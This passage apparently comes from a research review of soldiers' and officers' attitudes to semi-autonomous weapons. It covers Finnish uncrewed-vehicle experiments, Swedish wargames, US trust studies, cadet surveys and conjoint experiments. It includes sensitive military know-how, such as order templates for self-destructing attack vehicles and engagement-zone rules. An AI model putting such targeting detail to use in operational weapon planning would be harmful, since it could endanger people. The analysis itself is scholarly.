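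The many ratings come from only five operators, who filled in the questionnaire repeatedly. Some of their complaints would probably disappear with a better product and more training, because the researchers built the interface solely for this experiment and the operators had only three hours to learn it. The operators thought that was too little, while the observers considered it adequate. The difficulty of choosing among many vehicles seems more likely to persist, because it comes from the number of vehicles, and a better screen can only ease it.

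### Orders that confused even a human

The most important finding came from the battles in which officers played the AI. These officers reported that the soldiers' orders were often flawed, incoherent or poorly structured. Many were ambiguous enough to mislead a human operator, who would normally have asked for clarification, delaying the action further.

A short order can have many possible readings. In an imaginary example, a soldier types "send one to the crossroads and stop the tank". Three Laykkas are nearby, there are two crossroads, and "stop" could mean blocking the road, firing a rocket or blowing up the Laykka, so the order has 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 possible readings. An officer with a map can rule out most of them, and a good AI might too, but neither can tell from the message whether the soldier is willing to lose the Laykka.

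Operators and observers concluded that even an AI with a human grasp of context would need fully structured, closed orders like a call for fire, the standard message an observer uses to request artillery. The items in a call for fire follow a fixed sequence, so the gun crew knows what each number refers to. The Finnish version is stricter than NATO's. Fully structured, closed orders are nearly the opposite of orders under mission command, which leave the method to the subordinate.

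Andersson and colleagues propose a ten-field template and give a sample order that uses it. The table combines the three fields on weapons. The third column is partly interpretation because the sample order has no full key.

| Field | Sample order | Probable meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Who to whom | Oper1 to Laykka11&Laykka14 | Operator 1 is ordering vehicles 11 and 14 |
| Location | P20 100 15-00 300 | A place 300 metres from reference point 20, in the direction 15-00 |
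| Action | Attack | The other choices are to defend, stall or self-destruct |
| Target | 26RL2 | A code for the target's type, activity, protection and number |
| Weapon type, fire mode and specification | Laykka11 MG 35 Full auto – Laykka14 Autodestruct | Vehicle 11 fires 35 machine-gun rounds on full automatic, and vehicle 14 blows itself up |
| Autonomy level | AI | Software carries out the order, instead of a person steering |
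| Engagement permission | Engage | The software may attack |
| Remarks | Laykka11 Autodestruct after Full auto | Vehicle 11 also blows itself up, once it has fired |

Finnish gunners have traditionally divided the circle into 6,000 units, which would make 15-00 due east. The operator is sending two vehicles against a target 300 metres east of a known point. One drives up and explodes, while the other fires its machine gun before exploding. The "100" in the location has no obvious place in the template. It could be the width of the area or a height. Someone trained in the format would presumably know which, but a soldier with half an hour's introduction might not.

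The sample also shows a weakness in the template. The instruction for vehicle 11 to destroy itself is under "remarks", the only field that allows free text. If the software read only the other fields, the vehicle would fire 35 rounds and not destroy itself. To follow the remark, the software would have to interpret ordinary language again. A designer could fix this by giving each vehicle its own list of successive actions.

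The second weakness is that the order has no time limit. At 10 km/h, the speed of the earlier model, a Laykka needs 108 seconds to cover 300 metres. An enemy vehicle moving at 20 km/h travels 600 metres in that time. The order does not specify whether the Laykka should follow the vehicle, explode at the vehicle's original position or wait for new instructions. Directive 3000.09, by contrast, provides for engagements that overrun their intended time.

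The experiment provides good evidence that free-form orders caused problems, but nobody used the template in a battle, so it doesn't show whether structured orders would work better under fire. Filling in ten fields takes time, though Andersson and colleagues suggest that buttons and ready-made orders could fill in most of them. Better training might also have improved the free-form orders. The conscripts had only a 30-minute introduction to the simulator, whereas artillery observers practise their calls until the sequence becomes a habit.

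Observers considered voice commands unnecessary because noise or clumsy phrasing could lead the AI to misinterpret them. Sweden's defence research agency, FOI, however, used the Wizard of Oz method in Virtual Battlespace to determine which voice commands a UGV would need in combat, according to Andersson and colleagues' 2024 paper. Spoken orders can also be structured, as when an artillery observer calls for fire over the radio. The Finnish results are evidence against vague orders, whether spoken or typed.

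### Narrow functions and a personal AI

The operators and observers welcomed AI for specific jobs, but not in every part of the vehicle. Andersson and colleagues sort these jobs into four "profiles". A tactical profile would recognise and follow targets and help aim at fast-moving ones. A reconnaissance profile would choose routes and detect enemy signals, while a support profile would help evacuate the wounded and carry ammunition. The operator would deal mainly with a master profile, which would handle navigation, coordinate groups of vehicles and pass orders to the other profiles.

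With this arrangement, an operator could trust the software to follow a tank without letting it choose a route. However, the master profile would recombine the functions, so if a vehicle drove to the wrong place, the operator might not know whether the route planner had failed or the master profile had misinterpreted the order.

The researchers also ask whether each operator should have a personal AI that trains alongside them from the start and adapts to their habits. They compare the bond that might form to people's attachment to the Tamagotchi, a toy pet that needs constant care. They acknowledge that someone else may have to take over a highly customised fleet if the operator is killed in battle. The idea also conflicts with their own conclusion that military AI must be predictable, because a replacement may struggle to predict software that has adapted to someone else.

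### Three zones on the map

Some of the Finnish battles showed that a Laykka attacking a tank near friendly trenches could kill soldiers on its own side. The researchers therefore propose a "non-fatal" zone in which the AI has no automatic permission to shoot or explode. They extend the idea to three zones with different permissions.

| Zone | What the software may do | Position of the human |
|---|---|---|
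| Engage freely | Attack a target it has identified, without asking | On the loop if the operator can still stop the attack, otherwise out of the loop |
| Ask first | Attack only after an operator gives permission | In the loop |
| No engagement ("non-fatal") | Neither attack nor enter the zone | Can override the ban in a dire situation |

In a hypothetical example, a platoon is in a trench with a river 800 metres in front of it. The commander lets the platoon's Laykka vehicles attack freely beyond the river. Between the river and a line 200 metres from the trench, they must request permission to attack. Inside that line, they may not attack. A Laykka beyond the river identifies an enemy fighting vehicle and destroys it without messaging anyone. A second enemy vehicle crosses the river by a bridge, and the nearest Laykka requests permission to attack. The operator checks that the platoon's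 scouts have left the bridge and gives permission. When a third enemy vehicle comes within 150 metres of the trench, the Laykka pursuing it stops at the 200-metre line.

A Laykka that explodes one metre outside a no-engagement zone can still hurt people inside it, so the commander has to add a margin for the blast and for errors in the vehicle's position. In the middle zone, where the vehicle needs the operator's approval to attack, jamming could stop the operator's answer from arriving. Whoever writes the rule has to decide before the battle whether the vehicle then waits or attacks after a delay. If it waits, the enemy can prevent it from attacking in that zone by jamming the link. If it attacks after a delay, jamming results in attacks without the operator's approval.

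Free engagement is also limited to "identified" targets, so it is stricter than it sounds. It resembles the air defence status "weapons tight", and the protection it gives depends on how well the software recognises targets. A patrol returning late through the free zone in a captured vehicle would rely entirely on that software to avoid being attacked.

Andersson and colleagues hold that only a human operator may lift the ban in the non-fatal zone. The possible casualties would then be known, and the operator who gave permission would be responsible. In the example, the operator might let the stopped Laykka pursue the third enemy vehicle. If the blast also wounds two soldiers at the end of the trench, the operator is responsible for their injuries.

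This seems fair if the operator knew where the two soldiers were. But the operators in the experiment had trouble understanding everything that was happening, and a narrow camera view may not show the end of a trench. Naming the operator also leaves out the platoon commander, who may have demanded the override or drawn the line too close to the trench. The rule does not cover the free zone, where the software could kill members of a friendly patrol without anyone having permitted that particular attack. The person who drew the zone would be an obvious candidate for responsibility in that case.

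The researchers deliberately left ethics out of the study. Their rule about responsibility is a design proposal, and the support for the vehicle among 458 soldiers does not show that they support the rule.

### Swedish officers around a board

The Finnish experiment needed hundreds of people and a virtual battlefield. FOI's *UNI-KASS* describes a board game that needs fewer resources and lets officers command machines that do not exist. The game simulates mechanised warfare on hexagonal tiles that represent different terrain. Game administrators use probabilities to decide which units the enemy detects and who wins each fight. A game normally takes an hour and a half, and researchers can change the terrain, scenario and pieces to suit their question.

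In *Consequences for Command and Control of Semi-Autonomous Systems for Mechanized Warfare*, Oskarsson, Svenmarck and colleagues report four workshops based on this game. Each workshop had three to seven officers from the Swedish Land Warfare Centre and four or five researchers. The officers planned a strategy, played a game and reviewed it, then repeated these steps with a second game before a final discussion. The first workshop dealt with command at platoon level and the second with command at company level. The third compared levels of autonomy, and the fourth introduced a heavy uncrewed combat vehicle in a delaying battle and a counter-attack.

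There is also a paper, one of eight nominees in ICCRTS's *Best Paper Award and Wrap-up*, from the 29th meeting of a conference on command and control. The International C2 Institute's *Call for Papers* (2024) dates that meeting to 2024. Two of the paper's four authors, Anna Pestrea and Alexander Melbi, helped design the game, so the team's praise for it as simple and efficient is not independent.

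In the first game of the third workshop, the machines had roughly present-day functions. They could move to a position, search an area and fire on command. In the second game, they had functions that the researchers expected in the future. They could cross different kinds of terrain, search an area defined relative to the company's position, follow a path undetected and carry out commands given earlier.

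The officers found only small differences between the two levels. They questioned where the UGV positioned itself and raised the problem of which targets it should attack first. They compared autonomous targeting to a loitering munition, which suggests that some saw it as an extension of a familiar weapon. They also wanted the new functions to support their existing combat techniques and tactics.

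The main benefit of extra autonomy is that an operator no longer has to steer the vehicle continuously, which saves a great deal of attention. The board game is poorly suited to showing this, because players move each piece by hand in a second or two, whether it represents a remotely driven vehicle or one that steers itself. Its results are therefore weak evidence that extra autonomy adds little. To detect the difference, researchers could give players a limited number of "attention points" each turn and require more of them to move the remotely driven vehicle.

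Speed had a more visible effect. A small drone could move six tiles, a heavy uncrewed vehicle or a crewed infantry fighting vehicle could move four, and a medium uncrewed ground vehicle could move two. The officers used drones for reconnaissance and thought the medium vehicle was best for watching or defending a fixed position. They could give the heavy uncrewed vehicle most of an infantry fighting vehicle's tasks and expose it to greater risk, although it was worse at detecting enemies. A platoon could command the heavy uncrewed vehicle with the same type of order it gave a crewed vehicle. The uncrewed vehicle could also act as a wingman to a crewed one or carry out its own tasks.

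The officers thought semi-autonomous functions were necessary for using the machines efficiently, because the functions reduce the operator's workload. They wanted software to navigate, search along a path and send positions from a drone to a ground vehicle. They also wanted it to detect, recognise and engage targets.

Engagement is a surprising item because the officers interviewed in Australia and Estonia wanted people to keep the decision to kill. The two views are compatible if the Swedish officers meant that software should aim and fire after a person approves, but not if they meant that it should select targets as well. It is unclear from the workshops which they meant, since Oskarsson and colleagues list the allocation of decision rights among the open questions.

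### Why every commander seemed overloaded

The Swedish team looked for a level of command that could take charge of the uncrewed vehicles. Commanders at platoon, company and battalion level all appeared heavily loaded, probably because the vehicles add work at each level and take little work away from the commander.

A platoon commander already has to fight from a moving vehicle. The medium UGV is slower and less capable off road than the rest of the platoon, so it needs its own terrain analysis. A route that suits the infantry fighting vehicles may leave it stuck, and somebody has to find it another route or accept that it will arrive late. At battalion level, the officers pointed to logistics and maintenance. A UGV has no crew to notice a loose track or repair damage, so another unit has to send people to it.

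The company level seems more promising because a separate command vehicle could run the machines. The officers wondered whether this unit would be just another platoon. The company commander would give its leader the same kind of high-level orders as she gives any other platoon commander, and the operators would handle the details. For example, she might order the unit to hold a ford until noon, and its leader would decide where each vehicle should stand.

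But an uncrewed platoon would give her one more subordinate. She already has four direct contacts, her three platoons and her battalion commander, and one of the majors in Huang and colleagues' study gave four as the limit. The new platoon would also need a leader, operators and a crewed vehicle, which lends some support to the Estonian officers who expected autonomous systems to require more people.

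The finding is tentative because nobody measured workload, and the published slides list the officers' judgements in short phrases, without the number of officers who shared them. A commander using unfamiliar pieces with a researcher beside the board may also feel busier than one who has used the machines for a year. Still, the same difficulty appeared at all three levels, so simply assigning the vehicles to a higher headquarters is unlikely to solve it.

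### Testing trust with machines that break

Real machines have software faults and sensor failures, which do not occur in a board game or when a hidden officer plays the machine. *LandX22* records a field trial in Norway in which a UGV called Tor had trouble with its sensor hardware and at times with driving itself. Soldiers who deal with such failures may come to trust a machine less than those who have used it only in a simulator.

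A US Army laboratory has tried to track soldiers' trust in autonomous systems from planning to the firing range. In *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) collected data from 114 soldiers, mostly infantry, at six events. The laboratory belongs to the Army's Armaments Center, whose engineers also helped build the test settings. A drone that drops munitions and a four-legged robot with a gun appear repeatedly in the study.

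| Event | Soldiers | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Table-top exercise | 13 | Fought two imaginary actions without robots, then with those expected in 2030 and in 2040 |
| Drone demonstration | 10 | Handled four drone systems and watched live fire |
| Virtual environment | 26 | Used an armed drone and an armed robot in simulation |
| Force-on-force exercise | 18 | Trained on new systems, then used them against an opposing force with simulated munitions |
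| Engineering event | 23 | Used the four-legged robot and AI planning software in platoon exercises |
| Live-fire event | 24 | 18 dropped training rounds from the drone, and six trained with the robot's gun |

The table-top exercise let the soldiers compare different numbers of machines. The 2030 force had four armed robots and five lethal drones, and the 2040 force had twice as many of each. At the live-fire event, the researchers varied how well the drone performed for three groups of soldiers. This could help show whether trust is "calibrated", meaning it rises and falls with the machine's actual reliability.

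The laboratory wrote its own questionnaire because existing ones came mainly from civilians or from young service members with little experience of soldiers' operations. It asked soldiers to choose between AI and a "battle buddy" for tasks such as providing covering fire, protecting a flank and carrying out kill orders without close supervision. Questions about specific tasks like these suit infantry soldiers better than asking whether they trust automation in general.

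Mezzacappa and colleagues conclude that this version of the questionnaire may not be a clear measure of trust. They applied factor analysis, which looks for questions whose answers tend to rise and fall together, to data from the virtual environment, the force-on-force exercise and the engineering event. They found four groups of questions. The first three concerned whether the machine worked and followed the plan, whether it was dangerous or negligent, and how it compared with a soldier. The fourth contained positive questions about trust, yet it counted negatively in the model.

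They suspect that some questions were confusing or asked about two things at once. An invented example is "the robot is accurate and safe to work beside". A soldier who thinks the robot is accurate but dangerous can't express both opinions in one answer. If he chooses the middle of the scale, his answer looks the same as that of a soldier with no opinion.

The laboratory was still processing its data when the paper appeared, and the paper gives no trust scores, so it cannot show whether these 114 soldiers trusted the machines or whether experience made them more or less trusting. The study could eventually show how experience affected trust, because eleven members of one platoon reported their trust in the lethal drone throughout the force-on-force exercises, from before their training until after the company's missions. Researchers also put cameras and microphones on operators and commanders,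 so they can compare what soldiers wrote about a machine with what they did and said while using it.

The clearest results so far are the equipment failures. The drone trials at the live-fire event stopped when all three aircraft had broken. The armed robot malfunctioned before the researchers could test it with live fire at static targets, and only four of the six soldiers could adjust its sights and finish a round of practice. A table-top exercise would have given soldiers no reason to expect these failures.

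The laboratory took difficulties and errors from the earlier table-top and force-on-force exercises, by both soldiers and machines, and built them into the virtual environment. In a Wizard of Oz experiment, the officer playing the AI could similarly make planned mistakes, such as sending one vehicle in ten to the wrong crossroads, while researchers observed how long the platoon kept giving the AI orders.

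## Surveys of cadets, soldiers and officers

In early 2019, researchers from the University of New South Wales surveyed more than 800 officer cadets and midshipmen at the Australian Defence Force Academy, where future officers of all three services study together. They asked how willing the respondents would be to serve beside armed robots. In *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Galliott and Wyatt (2020) said they believed it was the largest survey of military views on autonomous technology up to that time.

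Nearly all the respondents were between 18 and 24, and about 27 per cent were women. Of all respondents, 45 per cent were in the Army, 33 per cent in the Air Force and 22 per cent in the Navy. They were still preparing for their first command. Galliott and Wyatt do not give a response rate, so it is unclear whether cadets who did not answer the questionnaire felt differently about robots from those who did.

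### Four robots

The questionnaire described four "potentially lethal robots" and asked the cadets how willing they would be to deploy on a combat mission in a team with each one. The second column paraphrases the wording, which Galliott and Wyatt give in a note. The short names are not from the questionnaire, and the figures marked "about" are calculated from the published counts and percentages.

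| Robot | What it could do | Willing or somewhat willing | Unwilling or somewhat unwilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-controlled | Nothing without a human operator, who controls every function | about 94% | 3.3% |
| Assisted | Perform some preprogrammed functions by itself, under an operator's control | about 87% | 6.0% |
| Preprogrammed | Decide how to use force in predefined areas, without direct human oversight | 51.7% | about 32% |
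| Self-directing | Imitate human-level decisions, set itself tasks in any environment without human input, and learn from its mistakes | at least 13% | about 47% |

Cadets' willingness dropped most when the robot could decide how to use force. The share who were fully willing then barely changed, from 15.8 per cent for the preprogrammed robot to 13.2 per cent for the self-directing one. Most of the further loss of support came from cadets who had been only somewhat willing or unsure.

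Galliott and Wyatt conclude that "a significant majority" would be unwilling to deploy beside fully autonomous weapons. In their figures for the separate services, however, 41.9 per cent of Navy, 48.2 per cent of Army and 50 per cent of Air Force respondents were unwilling or somewhat unwilling to deploy beside the self-directing robot. These figures become a majority only if the unsure are counted as unwilling, and a cadet who ticks "unsure" may just want to know more about the robot.

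The survey's definitions of the robots matter more than those few percentage points. The self-directing robot sets its own tasks in any environment, which no known weapon does, and a cadet could have rejected it because of any one of its features. The preprogrammed robot is much closer to real weapons. Galliott and Wyatt treat it as semi-autonomous, but it uses force within its area without human oversight, so it would probably count as autonomous under US Directive 3000.09. If so, a narrow majority of the cadets were prepared to deploy beside an autonomous weapon, which is nearly the opposite of the published conclusion. In *Empirical Data on Attitudes Toward Autonomous Systems*, Galliott, Baggiarini and Rupka conclude more mildly from the same survey that cadets are open to working with autonomous systems under the right conditions.

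If the 815 or so respondents were a random sample of future officers, the 95 per cent margin of error would be about 3.4 percentage points, so the narrow majority in the survey could reflect a true share slightly below half. The eight-point gap between the Navy and the Air Force over the self-directing robot could also be due to chance.

### Rare views and missing reasons

Large surveys are good at finding rare views. Twenty-seven cadets, or 3.3 per cent, were reluctant to deploy even beside the remote-controlled robot. If researchers had interviewed 18 randomly chosen cadets instead, they would have had only a 45 per cent chance of meeting anyone with this view, and even if they had, they could not have told whether it was rare or common.

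The questionnaire does not show why the 27 cadets answered as they did, which an interviewer could have asked. Galliott and Wyatt suspect that the wording affected the answers. They doubt that these cadets would refuse to serve in a unit with a remotely operated gun turret or a Reaper drone, although the descriptions fit such equipment. The words "lethal robots" may have made some of them think of a film. Others may have objected to killing from a distance or expected the radio link to fail.

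Each explanation calls for a different response. Training might correct a false picture of the robot, but it would not fix a radio link, and a moral objection may not be a misunderstanding. Galliott and Wyatt recommend fact-based training to dispel myths, which assumes that the first explanation is correct. They also propose interviewing some of the same cadets, which could test that assumption.

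### Accuracy before cost

The cadets also rated how much 10 possible benefits and 13 possible risks influenced their willingness to deploy with autonomous systems. The table shows how many chose "important", the highest rating, for some of these.

| | Share who rated it "important" |
|---|---|
| **Benefits** | |
| Less harm to Australian forces, to allies and to civilians | 83–89% for each |
| New jobs and skills | 33.6% |
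| Lower costs | 26.5% |
| Less harm to enemy combatants | under 12% |
| **Risks** | |
| Inaccurate targeting and identification | over 86% |
| Lack of safety | 83% |
| Loss of human control | 75.5% |
| Unclear accountability | 59.4% |
| Weaker command authority | 53.8% |
| Weaker unit cohesion | 45.4% |

The cadets rated each item separately, so they could rate both accuracy and human control as important without saying which they would give up if a more accurate robot left them less time to intervene.

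Cost mattered little to the cadets, although defence planners regularly cite savings as a reason to adopt these systems. The Estonian officers whom Pekarev interviewed worried about spending on expensive technology, but they were closer to decisions about what to buy than cadets, who have no budgets. Galliott and Wyatt reasonably infer that savings are a poor way to persuade junior officers to accept robots.

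They are more worried that so few cadets cared about reducing harm to enemy combatants, and recommend more ethics training. The law of armed conflict permits attacks on enemy combatants, so these answers may be less alarming than they seem. It protects those who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight, and a question about them would have been a better test of the cadets' ethics. The ratings for service values are harder to explain away. Cadets called a conflict with these values "unimportant" more often than any of the other 12 risks.

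Fewer cadets rated accountability as important than rated loss of control as important. Galliott and Wyatt suggest that the cadets feared a robot "going rogue" more than questions of military accountability. Perhaps the cadets also assumed that the chain of command already settles who answers for a mistake, much as the Estonian officers named the commander. Another paper, *A consideration of how emerging military leaders perceive themes* (Galliott and Wyatt, 2021), reports how the cadets ranked who should be responsible for an error by the preprogrammed robot. The question specified that the robot was working in its assigned area "in accordance with the manufacturer's instructions", which rules out misuse, the most obvious reason to blame the operator.

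### Why ease of use came second

In a 2021 paper on the design of these systems, Galliott and Wyatt used the survey to examine what would make the cadets trust a robot enough to deploy it. One set of questions covered how well they could understand the system, how easy it was to use, how they felt while using it, and how well it suited their purpose and the operation. Another covered ways to find out:

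- who had authorised the robot's actions
- what it planned to do
- how much risk it would accept in targeting
- whether it had understood a command
- how confident it was in the decisions behind its actions

Galliott and Wyatt conclude that reliable, transparent decision-making and the operator's ability to monitor the robot meaningfully would matter more than difficulty of use or the idea of using an autonomous weapon. They expect neither difficulty nor the idea itself to be the main barrier.

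This ranking makes sense for a future officer. A platoon commander can give soldiers more practice with an awkward control panel, but practice will not help if the robot does not show which target it has chosen. In the Finnish experiment with the Laykka, soldiers often gave ambiguous orders. A simpler screen might only help them send the wrong order faster, but a robot that repeated its interpretation before moving, such as "attack the tank at the northern crossroads, then self-destruct", would let them correct it in time.

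However, the cadets were judging machines they had not operated. The officers who ran the Laykkas complained at length about sensitive controls and switching between vehicles, so ease of use may matter more once people manage several robots. The two qualities also overlap, because a robot that displays its plans is still hard to monitor if the operator has to open four menus to find them.

### Soldiers questioned after exercises

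*Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports the views of more than 130 soldiers, most of them American, collected between December 2023 and September 2024. Eighty-eight wrote free answers to 15 questions about fully autonomous weapons, and 140 rated ten statements about robots on the battlefield. The free answers give some of the reasons that the cadets' questionnaire missed. Two smaller groups, of 22 and ten, said how confident an AI would have to be before they acted on its report.

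The soldiers expected autonomous weapons to make a unit deadlier, help it survive and reduce its workload, but did not regard them as teammates or substitutes for human fighters. They wanted a weapon that could accurately distinguish targets from everything else. It also had to show its status, what its software had concluded and how. Commanders and operators had to be able to control it at every stage of an attack, above all with an emergency stop.

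The soldiers' main concerns included ease of use, reliability, mobility, power, weight and ruggedness. The cadets had different priorities. The soldiers were probably thinking of equipment they would have to carry, charge and repair, though the questions in the two surveys also differed.

The soldiers' limits on autonomy varied widely. Some would never use a lethal autonomous weapon. Others would accept one if a person supervised it, gave permission or pulled the trigger, and some would let AI identify, target and engage. Soldiers were generally more comfortable with AI for surveillance and for detecting and identifying targets. Mezzacappa and colleagues do not report how many soldiers took each position, so on this point their survey provides qualitative evidence, as a large set of interviews would.

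In free answers, the soldiers asked for at least 90 per cent accuracy in telling friend from foe. Some suggested 100 per cent for friendly forces and civilians, with no chance of friendly fire. No test could establish 100 per cent accuracy, because an imperfect system can pass by chance. For example, a system that misidentifies one friendly vehicle in a hundred has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 independent tests without an error (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

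Soldiers accepted less when they had to name a figure for the AI's reported confidence, with averages from 70 to 80 per cent. If an AI's confidence is accurate, one in four of the targets it reports at 75 per cent is something else, which is hard to reconcile with a ban on friendly fire. One explanation is that the questions covered every phase from finding a target to attacking it, and acting on an early report may only mean pointing a camera at the location. Mezzacappa and colleagues advise caution with these thresholds because so few people answered.

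The researchers approached some soldiers in person after force-on-force exercises and recruited others online. The timing may well have affected the answers. Soldiers who have just carried spare batteries through the rain are likely to mention battery life and weather, two of the weaknesses that respondents named. Soldiers who have just won with the help of drones may be more enthusiastic than they will be a month later. Asking the same people again after three months would show which opinions lasted.

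The questionnaire may have encouraged favourable answers too. Its free-text section asked respondents for guidance to engineers developing fully autonomous lethal weapons, so soldiers who opposed such weapons had little to contribute. This weakens the finding that respondents generally encouraged development. Mezzacappa and colleagues also say that their questions did not distinguish clearly enough between semi-autonomous and fully autonomous weapons, and they want future surveys to ask simpler questions about specific systems that soldiers have just used.

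### Finnish officers and cyberwarfare

Turunen and Keinonen (2026) surveyed students taking Finland's general staff officer course in 2023 and 2025 for *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*. The 134 respondents, 69 per cent of those invited, had served for roughly ten to fifteen years and came from all branches of the armed forces and from the Border Guard. They rated six statements on a five-point scale from "fully disagree" to "fully agree", and about two thirds added comments.

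Three statements were about AI in military operations generally. The first was that advanced AI could independently manage precisely defined and limited operations, "including giving orders to soldiers". The other two were that armies should restrict AI to routine data collection and monitoring, and that officers could rely directly on an AI's picture of the battle. The remaining statements were about cyber operations and the changing character of war.

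Turunen and Keinonen told the officers to assume that the law permitted each idea and that other NATO members had approved something similar. This helped separate the officers' own judgement from legal doubts, but it also removed two good reasons to reject an idea, so their approval does not show that they would accept the same system in practice.

In their comments on the first statement, many officers insisted that a person must decide when lives, lethal force or legal liability are at stake. Some made an exception for cases with practically only one possible order, which an AI could give as well as a human. One suggestion was that AI could command autonomous systems but not people. The statement is about machines giving orders, whereas the usual question is about people giving orders to machines, so an officer who rejects it might still be willing to command a robot.

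The officers were prepared to trust an AI's picture of the battle if the army had tested the system thoroughly and they understood how it worked. Some thought it would often be better than a human's, but the officers still wanted people to help interpret it. Turunen and Keinonen summarise the general condition as a "human on the loop", yet in many of their comments the officers gave humans the last word, which is closer to a human in the loop. The difference matters a great deal in cyberwarfare, because an operation may be over before a supervisor reads the first alert.

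Several officers compared cyber operations with uncertain consequences to artillery fire, whose effects nobody can fully predict either, and considered the usual risk assessment sufficient for deciding whether to carry them out. They would take greater risks to defend the state's existence than in an attack. Such an assessment sets a looser limit than a boundary on a map, which can keep a ground vehicle west of a stream but is of little use for software that spreads between networks.

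By autumn 2025, opinion had moved strongly against restricting AI to routine tasks. Most responses favoured using it as widely as possible, often because restrictions would give adversaries an advantage. Each course has different students, so the survey does not show that individual officers changed their minds.

### Comparison with the public

In January 2026, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including China, Finland, the United Kingdom and the United States. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports how they rated six military uses of AI, from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three uses were non-lethal, such as analysing satellite images to find supply routes. The other three were identifying targets for air strikes, suggesting attack options during combat, and running a defence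 system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

People in every country rated the non-lethal uses higher on average and gave the autonomous defence system the lowest rating. Even so, the system's average fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89.

The questions in the two surveys differ too much to show that the public accepts autonomous weapons more readily than the Australian cadets did. The public judged whether a defensive system was appropriate, while the cadets said whether they would go into combat beside a robot that sets its own tasks. A person may approve of a weapon and still not want to fight beside it. The surveys were also seven years apart, and Australia was not one of the nine countries in the public survey.

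Another Ipsos poll, which the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots commissioned, is closer in time and place to the cadet survey. Galliott and Wyatt report that, of the 1,000 Australians polled, 59 per cent opposed autonomous weapons, 16 per cent supported them and 25 per cent were unsure. About 47 per cent of the cadets were reluctant to deploy with the self-directing robot, so they may have been less opposed than the public. But the two surveys measured different things, since a cadet who opposes a weapon might still deploy with it if ordered.

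The best way to compare military and civilian views is to ask both groups the same questions. *An Empirical Survey that Reveals Common Ground for the Ethical Debate* (2019) covers Dutch defence personnel and civilians, and found anxiety about autonomous weapons in both groups. In an experiment with officers at two American war colleges, Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* varied the details of the system they judged. Another experiment, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), compared West Point cadets with the public.

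### From the cadets of 2019 to the officers of 2026

Cadets who were 18 to 24 in early 2019 are now about 25 to 31, and many of those who stayed in the forces have probably commanded a platoon or its equivalent. They answered the survey before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine made small drones a daily part of war and before chatbots became common. They had also had little chance to be disappointed by equipment, unlike the lieutenant colonels whom Neads and colleagues interviewed a year later.

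The public survey gives a reason to think such changes matter. The strongest predictor of support for military AI was a belief that AI in general benefits society. Each additional point on the seven-point scale for that belief was associated with 0.45 points more support, compared with 0.17 for each point towards a more hawkish view of military force. If officers form their opinions similarly, several years of using AI at home and at work could have shifted their answers considerably. The direction is hard to guess, because an officer whose chatbot invents facts may become more sceptical. The survey was also taken at a single moment, so it cannot show that the belief causes the support.

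The 2019 percentages are therefore a poor estimate of what Australian officers think today. The overall pattern is more likely to have lasted, since American soldiers in 2023 and 2024 and the public in 2026 were also more comfortable with machines that find things than with machines that kill without supervision.

Australia could find out by surveying officers who attended the academy in 2019 and current cadets, using the original four descriptions. If only the officers answer differently from the 2019 cadets, their service is the most likely cause. If both groups' answers have changed in the same way, the cause is more likely to be something that affected both, such as the war in Ukraine or the spread of everyday AI.

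## Experiments that vary the system and the oversight

Every Australian cadet in the 2019 survey read the same description of the self-directing robot, so the answers cannot show which of its features put them off. Researchers can find out by describing different versions of a machine to people and comparing the ratings. A conjoint experiment does this for many features at once.

### How a conjoint experiment works

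The researcher lists the system's attributes, such as its purpose and degree of autonomy, and writes two or more levels for each. A computer randomly picks one level for each attribute and combines them into a profile of one possible system. The respondent rates the profile, then receives another generated the same way. In some designs, the respondent chooses between two profiles instead of rating one.

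The researcher groups the ratings by the level of one attribute and compares the averages. The other features in the profiles were assigned at random, so they should be about equally mixed in each group. A difference too large to be due to chance therefore comes from the attribute being compared.

Suppose officers rate their trust in versions of the unarmed supply vehicle that differ only in what the vehicle does if the radio link fails and what it carries. They answer on a scale from 1 to 5, and the researcher rescales the answers to run from 0 to 1. All the figures below are invented.

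| Average trust (invented figures) | Carries water | Carries ammunition | Both loads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops if the link fails | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Drives on if the link fails | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The averages in the last column are called marginal means. The difference between them, −0.15, is the average marginal component effect (AMCE) of driving on. It is the mean change in a judgement when one attribute changes and the others are averaged over:

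AMCE = Σ p(*b*) × [Y(drives on, *b*) − Y(stops, *b*)]

Here *b* is the load, p(*b*) is the share of profiles with that load, and Y is the average rating. With equal shares of water and ammunition, the sum is 0.5 × (0.65 − 0.70) + 0.5 × (0.35 − 0.60) = −0.15, or −0.6 points on the original five-point scale.

Officers hardly mind a vehicle driving on with water but mind a great deal when it carries ammunition, a difference the average does not show. The average also depends on the mix of profiles. If four loads in five had been water, the same opinions would have produced an AMCE of only −0.09.

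### Nine attributes and about a hundred officers

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a study that used this method in October 2023 with officers attending the US Army and Naval War Colleges. The American forces draw future generals and admirals from these colleges' students. Lushenko is an Army officer who teaches at the Army War College. Most of the respondents were between 36 and 55. According to his article for the Modern War Institute, nearly a hundred officers took part and gave more than 800 ratings.

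Each officer imagined a large war in which the US Army used a new AI technology against an equally matched enemy. They read nine randomly drawn profiles and rated their trust in each technology from strong distrust to strong trust. Lushenko defines trust as the decision to use a technology in the belief that it will reliably perform as expected.

The table compares one level of each attribute with the baseline Lushenko chose. Trust runs from 0 to 1.

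| Attribute | Baseline | Level compared | Change in trust | Average trust at that level (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Strikes | Intelligence collection | +0.07 | 0.68 (0.64–0.72) |
| Precision | Moderate | Maximum | +0.11 | 0.70 (0.67–0.73) |
| Autonomy | Shared between human and machine | Full | −0.09 | 0.59 (0.56–0.62) |
| Civilian deaths | 0–2 | The highest number | −0.31 | 0.47 (0.43–0.50) |
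| Contribution to the mission | Medium | High | +0.05 | 0.67 (0.64–0.70) |
| Regulation | None | International | +0.09 | 0.67 (0.64–0.70) |
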